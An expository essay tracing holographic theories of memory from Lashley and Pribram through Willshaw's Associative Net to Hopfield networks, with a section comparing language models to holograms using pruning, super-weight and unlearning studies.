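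In 1942 Lashley suggested that perceptions and memories might consist of interfering waves in the cortex. His former colleague Karl Pribram, who became the best-known advocate of the hologram theory, recalls in *Nonlocality and Localization in the Primate Forebrain* (1983) that this idea never satisfied Lashley, who could not see what in the brain would produce the waves or how they would give rise to a percept or a memory. Willshaw mentions another difficulty. Memories survive epileptic fits, as well as cooling and anaesthesia that severely reduce the brain's activity, so they can hardly consist of vibrations that have to keep going.

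A hologram seemed to solve both problems. It shows how interfering waves can store an image, and once developed, it lasts in the dark. In 1956, Raymond Beurle had proposed that two waves of activity crossing the cortex could leave a trace from which either wave would later regenerate the other. The physicist Pieter van Heerden pointed out in 1963 that this closely resembled holography.

Pribram also had experimental reasons for rejecting the main alternatives. Wolfgang Köhler had proposed that seeing a shape sets up an electric field of the same shape in the cortex. Lashley laid gold foil over the cortex of animals, Roger Sperry inserted strips of mica, and Pribram injected a cream that caused gross electrical abnormalities. All of this should have distorted the fields, yet the animals could still tell visual patterns apart. (Pribram's cream did make them learn five times more slowly.)

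When Pribram's laboratory recorded from single cells in the visual cortex, each one responded to a mixture of things, such as the angle of a line, its direction of movement and its colour. A few also responded to particular sound frequencies. These results counted against the view, held by others, that each feature of a scene had its own detector neuron. Pribram compared the cells to an audience whose members are asked to raise their hands if they are blond, and then if they are wearing red sweaters. Each question produces a different pattern of hands, but nobody in the audience represents just one feature.

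In *The possibilities of neural holographic processes within the brain*, Westlake (1970) called holography the only known code that is truly distributed. He also thought it might explain some odd effects of brain damage, such as polyopia, in which a patient sees several copies of one object.

Lashley's results are weaker evidence for holograms than this suggests. A memory can survive damage because it is spread out or because the brain has several copies of it. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) considers how copies would protect against the scattered death of neurons, which he puts at about 100,000 a day, or one in a million. If three or five well-separated neurons each stood for the same concept, the chance of losing even two of them in a lifetime would be about one in ten million. Large lesions are a harder test of this explanation, but a rat can also learn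 a maze by sight, touch and smell, and a bigger lesion is likely to deprive it of more of these.

### The missing laser

A hologram's ability to recall one wave from another depends on coherence, meaning that the waves keep to a single frequency and a fixed phase relation. To have the same ability, the brain would need something equally steady. Westlake proposed the train of electrical impulses that a neuron sends out. He matched the phase of the light to the interval between impulses, and its amplitude to their height.

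Cavanagh, in *Two Classes of Holographic Processes Realizable in the Neural Realm*, objected that Beurle's and Westlake's proposals both required impulse trains of one frequency with fixed relative phases, and that neurons cannot fire so steadily. At 50 impulses a second, a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so a drift of 10 milliseconds would make two trains cancel instead of reinforcing each other. The brain also uses firing frequency to carry information, such as the strength of a stimulus, which it could not do if the frequency had to stay constant.

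Van Heerden had seen the problem and suggested that calibrating pulses might keep the waves in step. Willshaw and his colleagues replied in 1970 that nobody had yet demonstrated a stable periodic source of excitation in the brain. They also doubted that nervous tissue could carry waves as a transparent medium carries light, because some neurons do not respond in proportion to their input. This difference is critical for any theory in which the waves are literal.

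Cavanagh tried to save the theory by giving up exact timing. In one version of his proposal, a neuron signals by firing faster (+1) or slower (−1) than its resting rate, averaged over some period. Suppose that a storage cell receives one such signal, a, from one pattern and another, b, from a second pattern, and that its readiness to pass signals on changes in proportion to (a + b)², as the exposure of a holographic plate does. The square equals 2 + 2ab, because a² and b² are both 1. If a later arrives alone, the variable part of the change, 2ab, multiplies it to give 2a²b, which equals 2b, so the cell has recovered b from a.

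In Cavanagh's scheme, fixed connections between neurons replace the coherence of light by ensuring that the same two signals always meet at the same cell. The scheme keeps the algebra of the hologram but does not need the physical conditions that make a hologram possible. It does need cells whose responses change in the right way, and Cavanagh acknowledged that the basis of such changes was unknown.

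### The Holophone

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at the University of Edinburgh, wanted a counterpart of the hologram that would store sequences in time, such as a tune. In 1968 he described the Holophone, a bank of resonators that each respond to a narrow band of frequencies and feed their own amplifier. While a signal plays, the device measures how much energy each resonator passes, then turns up that resonator's amplifier in proportion. If someone later plays in part of the signal, the Holophone continues from where that part stops.

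The amplifier settings record how closely the signal matches time-shifted copies of itself. A fragment of an irregular signal matches the original well at only one shift, so the correct continuation stands out from the rest of the output.

Gabor (1968), in *Holographic Model of Temporal Recall*, offered a rival that he considered a closer analogue of holography. It multiplies three values of the signal together, just as recall from a hologram involves the three factors in AB*B. But later that year he found a fault in it, which he explains in *Improved Holographic Model of Temporal Recall* (1968). Given a fragment, his model could recall what came before it as well as what came after. People who have learned a sequence by rote can easily continue it but have great difficulty going backwards, if they can do it at all. The Holophone already had this human weakness, and Gabor changed his own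 model to include it. (The Holophone can produce the earlier part of a signal, but only in reverse, and only if someone plays the fragment backwards.)

So the model that was more like a hologram was less like a memory. The Holophone had a worse problem, however, which it shared with holograms. Willshaw calculated how strong the recalled signal would be compared with the noise around it:

signal-to-noise ratio = length of the cue ÷ total length of everything stored.

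This ratio is always below 1 because a cue is shorter than the signal it comes from, but accurate recall needs a ratio much larger than 1. Simulations roughly agreed with the formula. With one stored random signal of 801 elements and a cue of 400, the ratio was 0.51, against a predicted 0.50. With ten stored signals of 151 elements each and a cue of 106, it was only about 0.05. In the one exception, the stored signal begins with a single sharp pulse, and playing that pulse recalls the rest almost without noise, as a plain reference beam does for a hologram.

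Van Heerden defended holograms by pointing out that no method of retrieval could beat their signal-to-noise ratio by more than a factor of two. He was thinking of finding a given line of text in a library of 300 books, which a hologram does well because it only has to produce one bright spot in the right place. Willshaw and his colleagues had a different task in mind, which was to reconstruct the missing part of a pattern.

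The Holophone would also be very difficult for the nervous system to implement. To record a ten-second signal, each resonator would have to respond to a band of frequencies less than a tenth of a cycle per second wide, and its tuning could not drift.

### A memory without waves

Gabor observed that any system able to record how two patterns correlate can imitate a hologram. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) builds on this with designs for two such systems that work without interference. The first uses cards with pinholes and an ordinary lamp. The second, the Associative Net, is a grid of switches.

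One set of lines in the net carries the cue and another set, crossing it, carries the answer. There is a switch at every crossing, and all the switches start off. To store a pair of patterns, you activate the cue's lines and the answer's lines together, and turn on every switch where two active lines cross. A switch that is already on stays on. Three of the pairs that the 1969 paper uses as an example are:

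- cue 1, 2, 3 with answer 4, 6, 7
- cue 2, 5, 8 with answer 1, 5, 7
- cue 2, 4, 6 with answer 2, 3, 6

Each pair calls for nine switches. Two of the switches serve two pairs each, so 25 of the 64 end up on:

| Cue line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| 2 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| 3 | | | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| 4 | | ● | ● | | | ● | | |
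| 5 | ● | | | | ● | | ● | |
| 6 | | ● | ● | | | ● | | |
| 7 | | | | | | | | |
| 8 | ● | | | | ● | | ● | |

To recall an answer, you activate the cue's lines and count how many signals reach each answer line through switches that are on. An answer line fires if its count reaches a threshold equal to the number of active cue lines. Suppose only lines 2 and 5 of the second cue are available. Answer lines 1, 5 and 7 each receive two signals, lines 2, 3, 4 and 6 receive one, and line 8 receives none. With the threshold at two, lines 1, 5 and 7 fire, which is the correct answer. Line 2 alone would not have been enough, because it belongs to all three cues, so seven answer lines would fire.

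The net can also still work after some damage. If the switch between cue line 5 and answer line 1 fails, the full cue 2, 5, 8 sends only two signals to answer line 1. Lowering the threshold from three to two restores the right answer, since no wrong line receives more than one signal.

But the net can become too full. Storing the paper's fourth pair (cue 1, 3, 7; answer 3, 4, 8) brings the number of switches that are on to 32, half the total. The cue 1, 2, 3 now produces 3, 4, 6, 7 instead of 4, 6, 7. Answer line 3 fires by mistake because other pairs happened to turn on all three switches that connect it to this cue.

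Willshaw worked out how much a large net can hold before such mistakes become common. Suppose that there are N lines in each direction, that each pattern uses M of them, and that the net stores R random pairs. The fraction p of switches that are on is then given by

1 − p = e^(−RM²/N²).

A wrong answer line fires only if all M of its switches on the cue's lines are on, which has a probability of p^M. Nearly N lines could make this mistake, so there will be about one false line per answer when Np^M = 1. It takes about M log₂N bits to specify one answer, and so about RM log₂N bits for all of them. Combining these equations and dividing by the N² switches gives

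bits per switch = (ln p)(ln(1 − p)) / ln 2.

The information stored per switch is greatest when half the switches are on, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 bits. A switch can hold at most one bit, so at best the net stores 69% of what its switches could hold. At that maximum, each pattern should use only about log₂N lines.

The 69% is a limit for infinitely large nets. The figure is about 55% for a net with a million input lines and a million output lines, a size Willshaw thought plausible for a piece of nervous tissue. Such a net could hold more than a billion pairs, with 20 active lines in each pattern. It could also be made to work after half of its active switches failed at random, but then it could hold only about 39 million pairs, and each pattern would need 84 active lines.

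The threshold makes recall much cleaner in the net than in the Holophone. Weak, unwanted signals reach the answer lines in both systems, but in the net they have no effect unless they add up to the threshold. A hologram has no such cut-off, because light waves simply add. Neurons carry waves poorly because they don't respond in proportion to their input, but that same property improves recall here.

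If you shift the cue sideways, a hologram can produce a correspondingly shifted image, but the net treats the shifted cue as a different pattern. Van Heerden objected to this because people recognise a face at many distances and angles. Willshaw and his colleagues conceded that their model could not explain this ability, and said that his couldn't either.

The net is easier to imagine in a brain. Its lines would be nerve fibres and its switches would be synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse would turn on when the cells on both sides fired together, a rule similar to one Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949. Willshaw found a close match in David Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. In Marr's theory, each output cell learns to respond to patterns of activity among some 200,000 fibres that cross it. Willshaw noted that nobody had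 yet verified the theory's central assumption, that the synapses between those fibres and the output cells can change.

The paper on the Associative Net appeared fifteen months before Westlake called holography the only truly distributed code. Each switch in the net can serve many memories, and each memory uses many switches, so the net's code is distributed on any ordinary definition. Westlake could have replied that he meant a stricter kind of distribution, in which any small fragment can restore the whole. Willshaw never claimed this for the net, but Lashley's experiments had not shown it in rats' brains either, since rats that lost more tissue did worse.

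The hologram was a success as a suggestion. Willshaw started from it and reached the net by looking for simpler devices that would do the same job. The last of the five questions, what the physics still contributes, is the easiest to answer here, because you can work out everything the net does without knowing anything about light.

### What Pribram claimed

By 1983 Pribram was defending a more modest theory than the one his critics and some of his admirers attributed to him. He saw holograms and brains as two examples of a mathematical idea of Gabor's, which is to store a transform of an image in place of the image itself, and he denied that the optical hologram was his primary model. The best-known transform, Fourier's, describes an image as a sum of regular stripes of different widths and angles. Another of his examples was the medical scanner that computes an image of the body from X-rays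 without storing an interference pattern.

He also denied that the theory conflicts with localization. What a part of the brain encodes depends on its precise connections with the senses and with other parts, while the holographic hypothesis concerns only how each part encodes its information. He did not offer it as a theory of the whole brain, either. He thought, for instance, that computer programs were a much better model of how people put actions in order.

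Most of the criticism, he said, was aimed at the idea of a single Fourier transform covering the whole visual field. He preferred a patchwork in which each small area has its own transform. The mathematical element of such a patchwork is a Gabor function, a set of stripes that fades out in all directions. Along one line it has the form

g(x) = e^(−x²/2σ²) cos(2πfx),

where f sets how closely the stripes are spaced and σ sets how wide an area they cover. Many cells in the visual cortex respond in roughly this way. Light in a central band excites them, light in the bands beside it inhibits them, and they respond best to stripes of a certain width and angle in one small part of the scene. Vision scientists still use Gabor functions to describe these cells.

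This is the part of the theory that has held up best, but it gives little support to the original argument. A Gabor function describes what makes a cell fire while an animal is looking at something, not how the animal stores a memory. Each patch also holds information only about its own part of the image, so some of the patches cannot restore the whole image. Pribram made the theory fit the visual cortex better, but in doing so he weakened the property that had made holograms look like an answer to Lashley.

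### Where memories are

Feldman rejected both extreme views, that each concept has a single neuron and that every neuron takes part in every concept. By his time, researchers called any model of the second kind "holographic", whether or not it involved waves. He thought that a brain has too few neurons to use a separate one for everything a person might remember, such as every outfit and posture of a grandmother. Small groups would be enough, because 100 on-off units can form about 10³⁰ patterns. Willshaw's result also supports small groups, since a net with a million lines stores most when each pattern uses about 20 of them.

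Researchers can now look for an engram, the trace of a particular memory. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT gave a mouse shocks in a chamber and labelled neurons in its hippocampus, a region important for memory, that were active as it learned to fear the chamber. When the group later used light to switch on those neurons in a different chamber, the mouse froze as if afraid. Activating a small, identifiable set of cells was enough to bring back at least part of the memory, which would be hard to explain if every part of the brain held it equally.

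The memory was stored in more than one place, though. In 2022 the group reported that, of 247 mouse brain regions surveyed, 117 probably held part of one such fear memory. Reactivating the labelled cells in several regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating them in one. If a rat's memory of a maze is spread over many regions in a similar way, a larger lesion will usually destroy more of it, even though the regions have different functions.

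## Language models as holograms

Bill Benzon, who writes about literature and cognition, read about Pribram's neural holograms in *Scientific American* in 1969. More than fifty years later, after studying ChatGPT's memory for texts, he proposed that the model's weights are a holographic memory. He introduced the idea as "just a metaphor, nothing we have to commit to", but added that he ultimately thought it was more than that.

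In Benzon's account, the weights hold all the training texts on top of one another, as a single holographic plate can hold several pictures. Learning to predict the next word means working out how each word in its context correlates with all the others. The prompt then acts as the reference beam, and the model searches its whole memory to produce each new piece of text. Benzon compares this to what Miriam Yevick called "one-shot" access in 1975, which searches everything in a single pass.

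| Hologram | Language model | How far the match goes |
|---|---|---|
| The plate | The weights | Real: many items share one lasting record |
| Exposures to several pictures | Training on many texts | Partial: exposures add up, but each training step also depends on what earlier steps did to the weights |
| Interference between two light waves | Correlations between words | Only verbal: ordinary weights have no phase |
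| The reference beam | The prompt | Mostly verbal: the beam must match one from the recording, but a prompt can be new |
| The beam lights the whole plate | The calculation uses every weight | True of some models |
| The picture that reappears | The next piece of text | Only verbal: the plate gives back a recorded wave, while the model computes probabilities |
| A fragment shows the whole scene | A damaged model still knows a little about everything | The transferred conclusion |

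The similarities between language models and holograms that hold up don't depend on light. The Associative Net also stores many items in one record and uses a cue to retrieve one of them. The claim that a language model goes through its whole memory is false for many current systems. Wesel (2025) points out in *Language models are getting harder to kill* that most leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks.

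Benzon saw that a language model does more than store and retrieve. He was especially interested in its ability to rewrite plain prose in the style of Hemingway. In an earlier paper, he and David Hays had suggested that Homer's comparison of Achilles to a lion works by convolution. This mathematical operation would combine the two images and bring out the way of fighting they share, but Benzon and Hays could not point to a machine that did this.

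### Convolution without light

Convolution is also the basis of holographic reduced representations, a method Tony Plate developed in the early 1990s. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) traces the method to earlier holography-inspired models of memory that used convolution to link two items.

Plate represents each concept by a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually random and hundreds or thousands of entries long. To bind two vectors a and b, you compute their circular convolution,

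c_k = Σ_j a_j b_(k−j),

where the positions wrap round from the end of the list to the beginning. The result is a third vector of the same length. To get b back from c, you compute the circular correlation of a with c, which is Σ_j a_j c_(k+j).

You can see the link with holography by using a Fourier transform to describe each vector by its frequencies. Binding then multiplies the two vectors frequency by frequency, giving AB. Recovery multiplies this by A*, giving |A|²B, just as shining one beam through a hologram reproduces the other. The analogy is formal, since binding and recovery use the same algebra as holography but involve no optics.

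For example, let COLOUR be the four-number vector (½, ½, ½, −½) and RED be (3, 1, 0, 2). The first entry of the bound vector is ½·3 + ½·2 + ½·0 − ½·1 = 2, and the whole vector is (2, 3, 1, 0). Correlating COLOUR with the bound vector gives a first entry of ½·2 + ½·3 + ½·1 − ½·0 = 3. The whole result is (3, 1, 0, 2), which is RED.

The recovery is exact because this COLOUR vector is equally strong at every frequency. A random vector would give only an approximate answer. Storing a second pair also adds noise. Binding SHAPE, (−½, ½, ½, ½), to CIRCLE, (1, 0, 3, 2), gives (2, 3, 0, 1). Adding the two bound vectors gives (4, 6, 1, 1), which represents a red circle. Retrieving the colour from this sum gives (5, 2, 0, 5), which is neither RED nor CIRCLE. A clean-up step therefore compares the result with every known vector by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. RED scores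 27 and CIRCLE 15, so the answer is RED.

As with the Holophone, the noise builds up as the memory fills. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) points out that this noise limits how deeply one structure can be nested inside another.

Researchers still build such vectors into neural networks. *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (2024) uses them to detect malicious software. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) applies them to a well-known set of visual puzzles. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) binds each input to its own key so that one network can process several inputs at once. These networks bind by convolution because their designers built them to, so they are not evidence that an ordinary language model does the same.

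### More features than dimensions

Ordinary language models have something in common with an overfilled plate. As a network processes text, it passes along vectors of numbers called activations. A feature, such as the text being in French, often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network with more features than dimensions uses overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition, but it is unrelated to quantum superposition.

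You can fit three features into two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, you multiply the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and add the products. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A network can discard the negative readings, which leaves the right answer. If the first two features are present at that strength, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each appears at half strength. If all three are, they cancel and every reading is 0.

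The arrangement therefore works well as long as few features are present at once. It also works better in larger spaces, because two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1% when d is 10,000.

This interference resembles the blurring that happens when an experimenter records many pictures on one plate. In both cases, reading one item picks up traces of the others. But the plate stores pictures through the interference of light, whereas the overlap between features is an unwanted side effect of limited space.

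Superposition also concerns activations, while Benzon's proposal is about weights. The two are connected because the weights produce the activations, and training can change a feature's direction only by changing weights. As a result, according to Li and colleagues, if a model represents two people or brands by closely aligned vectors, an update meant to remove one also disturbs the other, even if they have no obvious connection in meaning.

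### What damage should do

If a language model stored its knowledge as a hologram does, each of its N weights would contribute a small share to every item. Deleting k weights would remove about k/N of each item, almost regardless of which weights were deleted, so damage should blur every item slightly without erasing any particular one. Researchers have tested this prediction by deleting weights.

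They usually measure the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words.

Deleting many of a language model's weights can do surprisingly little harm, but which weights are deleted matters far more than it would in a hologram. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that deleting 30% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, raised its perplexity from 17.7 to 20.9, and that deleting half raised it to 53.1. Those deletions used a method that tries to pick the weights that matter least. When the researchers deleted half the weights by a cruder rule based on size alone, perplexity rose to 2,583.

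The kind of damage matters too. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared the errors of damaged models with those of people who had lost language abilities. The quality of the match varied by 5.3% from one random choice of units to another when the damage was added noise, but by 23.6% when weights were set to zero.

A few of a language model's weights matter far more than the others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight, which they call a super weight, could make a model's perplexity about a thousand times worse and leave it unable to write. According to Apple, where the researchers worked, deleting thousands of other unusually large weights in Llama-7B did only slight harm. The super weight produces a very large activation that persists through the later layers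 and makes common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, those words become more likely and meaningful words less likely.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models. The table shows some of their results. The accuracy figures are for four-option science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

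| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → too large to measure | 80.3% → 25.6% |

In five other models, they deleted the largest weights and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in the activations, and the largest weights don't necessarily cause spikes. Wesel looked for spikes in four mixture-of-experts models and found true super weights in only one. He suspects that training that spreads the work among experts usually stops any one weight from becoming indispensable.

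Deleting a single super weight ruins everything a language model does, which refutes the prediction that deleting a few weights should do almost nothing. But because the damage is general, it doesn't show that any particular memory is stored in its own place. Deleting a super weight is more like breaking the laser that lights a hologram than scratching the plate that records it. To test the claim that damage erases nothing in particular, researchers need to look for a deletion that removes one ability and spares the rest.

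In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that switching off as few as five attention heads could cut a model's performance at one skill, such as mathematics, by up to 60% while largely sparing unrelated tasks. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Testing every head separately would have been slow, so the team switched off random groups, measured the model's accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. The heads identified for a skill were necessary but not sufficient for it, since a model that kept them but few others did poorly. The researchers also found heads that many skills depend on.

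### Finding and editing facts

Facts seem harder to separate than skills. Kevin Meng and other earlier researchers traced particular facts to particular layers and neurons, which suggested that a developer could correct a fact by editing the weights there. But as Bair and colleagues note, Peter Hase and others showed in 2023 that editing the weights where a fact seems to be stored isn't always the most effective way to change what the model does. Finding weights that matter for recalling a fact doesn't show that the fact is stored only there.

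In a 2025 study by Yihong Liu and colleagues, which Subramanian and colleagues summarize, language models fall somewhere between a filing cabinet and a hologram. The study looked at neurons that matter for a particular kind of relation between things. Each relation depends on many neurons, and some neurons serve several relations, much like the switches in the Associative Net. Switching off the neurons for one relation can affect others.

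*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between facts and other abilities. The researchers looked for weights that help a model answer harmful requests but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion), sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers bypassed the model's training to refuse. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

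Orgad and colleagues then used the same procedure on the weights behind answers to trivia questions. They could not remove factual knowledge without also weakening the model's ability to produce harmful answers, which fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. So on this test, factual knowledge looks more like a hologram than the ability to produce harmful answers does, though the weights involved may also support general language processing that both abilities need.

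### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some of what a model learns could help people build weapons, and developers would like to remove it without harming the rest. They could not do this if every weight held a little of everything the model had learned. Instead, they would have to keep the material out of the training data, or rely on refusals and filters that people can sometimes get around. This limitation matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

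The weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted don't solve this problem. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, and further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests. The deletion had disrupted this ability but left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

Unlearning methods are designed to remove knowledge from a model, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that brief retraining can often bring the knowledge back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods mainly suppress a model's outputs while its activations still carry the information.

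Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to control where a model stores knowledge from the start of training. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer (one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units) for biology. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved weights. They also trained the model on some of the other articles with those weights switched off, so that it would learn to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

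The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with 50 steps after a standard unlearning method. A model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects also needed 350 steps. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used this technique to test whether overlap makes knowledge harder to remove. They trained six models on the same data, applying the technique for between none and all of the training steps. The more they used it, the less the models' activations for biology overlapped with those for other subjects. They left the reserved weights in place and tried three ordinary unlearning methods on every model. Under two of the methods, the least entangled models lost about four times less of their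 other knowledge than the most entangled one for the same loss of biology. Under the third, they lost 1.3 times less, a difference within the margin of error. The training may have changed more than the overlap, but neither the data nor the unlearning methods can explain the result.

These experiments show an important difference between holograms and language models. In a hologram, light spreads the picture over the whole plate. Nothing comparable forces a network to spread each fact over all its weights, and Shilov and colleagues could largely confine a subject to a chosen part of the network. They did this with ordinary biology, in a model far smaller than those in use today, and they measured how well the model predicted text but did not test for dangerous abilities. They also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

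## Magnets and the memory of neural networks

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of simple neurons that obeys the same equations as a disordered magnet. Researchers had stopped using holograms to explain memory once they found simpler devices that did the same job. The theory of magnets lasted longer, because physicists used it to calculate how many memories Hopfield's network can hold. People who write about AI now use two words from this kind of work, "attractor" and "basin", for systems with no known equations.

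### Spins that cannot all agree

Each atom in a magnet behaves like a tiny bar magnet, which physicists call a spin. In the simplest models, a spin s_i points either up (+1) or down (−1), and each pair of spins has an energy of −J_ij s_i s_j, where J_ij is their coupling. If the coupling is positive, the energy is lower when the two spins point the same way. In an ordinary magnet such as iron, neighbouring spins have positive couplings, so the energy is lowest when all the spins point up or all point down. Marc Mézard notes in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024) that such a magnet can store one bit.

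A spin glass is a magnet with a disordered mixture of positive and negative couplings. Its spins can't satisfy every coupling at once. If three spins all have couplings of −1 with one another, each pair has a lower energy when its members point in opposite directions. Two of the spins can do this, but the third must then match one of them. Six of the eight possible arrangements have an energy of −1, and the other two, all up and all down, have an energy of +3. A large spin glass has a huge number of arrangements in which flipping any single spin would raise the energy.

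In a natural spin glass, the stable arrangements of spins arise by chance from the material. Hopfield proposed choosing the couplings so that these arrangements would be memories.

### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a memory that could find an item from part of its content. In his example, an ideal memory would retrieve the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from the misspelling "Vannier". He noted that any physical system can do this if it has many stable states and moves to the nearest one, and that it can be a useful memory if you can choose those states.

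| Spin glass | Hopfield's network |
|---|---|
| A spin, up or down | A neuron, firing or silent |
| The coupling between two spins | The strength of the connection between two neurons |
| The magnetic field on a spin | A neuron's total input |
| An arrangement that no single flip can improve | A memory |

Hopfield wrote the two states of a neuron as 1 and 0, but the algebra is shorter with +1 and −1. To store a set of patterns using a version of Hebb's rule, you start the connection w_ij between each pair of neurons at zero. For each pattern, you add 1 to w_ij if the two neurons are in the same state and subtract 1 if they are not. Each neuron then updates at random moments by adding up its inputs, h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j, where s_j is the state of neuron j. Its new state is the sign of the total, or stays the same if the total is zero. Like the Associative Net, the network uses a threshold, but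 it also feeds its output back in as its next input.

The energy of the network has one term for each pair:

E = −Σ_(i<j) w_ij s_i s_j.

Suppose that neuron i flips from s_i to −s_i while the others stay the same. If the connections are symmetric, so that w_ij = w_ji, the terms that contain neuron i add up to −s_i h_i before the flip and +s_i h_i after it. The energy therefore changes by

ΔE = 2s_i h_i.

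A neuron flips only when its state and its input have opposite signs, so s_i h_i is negative and each flip lowers the energy. The network therefore never repeats an arrangement, and because N neurons have only 2^N arrangements, it must eventually stop flipping.

The proof depends on both of its conditions, that neurons update one at a time and that the connection between any two neurons is the same in both directions. Suppose two neurons are joined by a connection of +1, with one in state +1 and the other in state −1. If one updates first, it copies the other and the network stops changing. If both always update at the same moment, they swap states forever. If instead the connection into the first neuron is +1 but the connection into the second is −1, the first copies the second and the second takes the opposite state to the first, so they never settle, even if they update one at a time.

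A network of four neurons can be worked out by hand. Suppose it stores the single pattern (+, −, +, −) and starts from (+, +, +, −), with the second neuron wrong. That neuron's input is (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3, so it flips and the energy falls from 0 to −6. The inputs to the other three neurons have the same signs as their current states, so none of them would have flipped if it had updated first. The table covers all 16 arrangements.

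| Neurons that differ from the pattern | Arrangements | Energy | Where the network ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | The pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The pattern |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | The pattern or its mirror image, depending on which neuron updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | The mirror image |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | The mirror image |

An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a system moves towards from a range of starting states called its basin. Hopfield measured basins in networks that each had 30 neurons and stored five random patterns. When he started a network from a memory with up to five neurons changed, it returned to the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With 12 changed, it did so about 20% of the time. From random starting points, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

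### How many memories fit

Hopfield's simulations suggested that a network of N neurons can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall breaks down. With 100 neurons and five patterns, recall was almost always perfect. With 15 patterns, about half were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns.

Other results seemed to contradict him. Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner had proved that the patterns are perfectly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them. For a million neurons, that limit is about 36,000, not 150,000. As a fraction of N, the limit shrinks towards zero in larger networks.

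Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, resolved the conflict with a technique that physicists had developed for spin glasses, the replica method, which averages over every possible set of random couplings. While the network recalls one pattern, the others act on each neuron as noise. This noise causes some errors, which weaken the pull of the recalled pattern and so allow more errors. Recall works only if the process stops early. If α is the number of patterns per neuron, and random updating adds no further noise, their equations reduce to

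√(2α) = erf(x)/x − (2/√π)e^(−x²).

Here x is the strength of the pattern's pull compared with the noise, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The right-hand side peaks at about 0.525, near x = 1.5, so the equation has no solution if α is above 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. Just below this limit, fewer than 2% of the neurons are in the wrong state. Just above it, recall fails abruptly, an example of a phase transition. Weisbuch and Posner had required perfect recall, while Amit and his colleagues allowed a few errors.

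The calculation also described states that nobody had tried to store. The memories have the lowest energy of all states only when α is below about 0.05. Between about 0.05 and 0.138, states that resemble none of the stored patterns have lower energies. Recall still works in this range because a network that starts close to a memory would have to cross an energy barrier to reach those states.

Physicists had reason to check the result because the simplest form of the replica method gives a negative entropy here, which is impossible. Stiefvater, Müller and Kühn (1996), in *Averaging and finite-size analysis for disorder*, simulated networks of up to 5,120 neurons. They started each network at a stored pattern and measured how closely its final state still matched. The results fell into two clearly separate groups, good matches and poor ones. From how the balance between the groups shifted with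 network size, they estimated a limit of 0.141 ± 0.0015. More refined calculations had stayed close to 0.138, a little under two error bars below the simulation's estimate.

Hopfield's estimate of 0.15 was slightly lucky. He had used states of 0 and 1, which make recall noisier, and he thought that switching to +1 and −1 would double the storage for a given accuracy.

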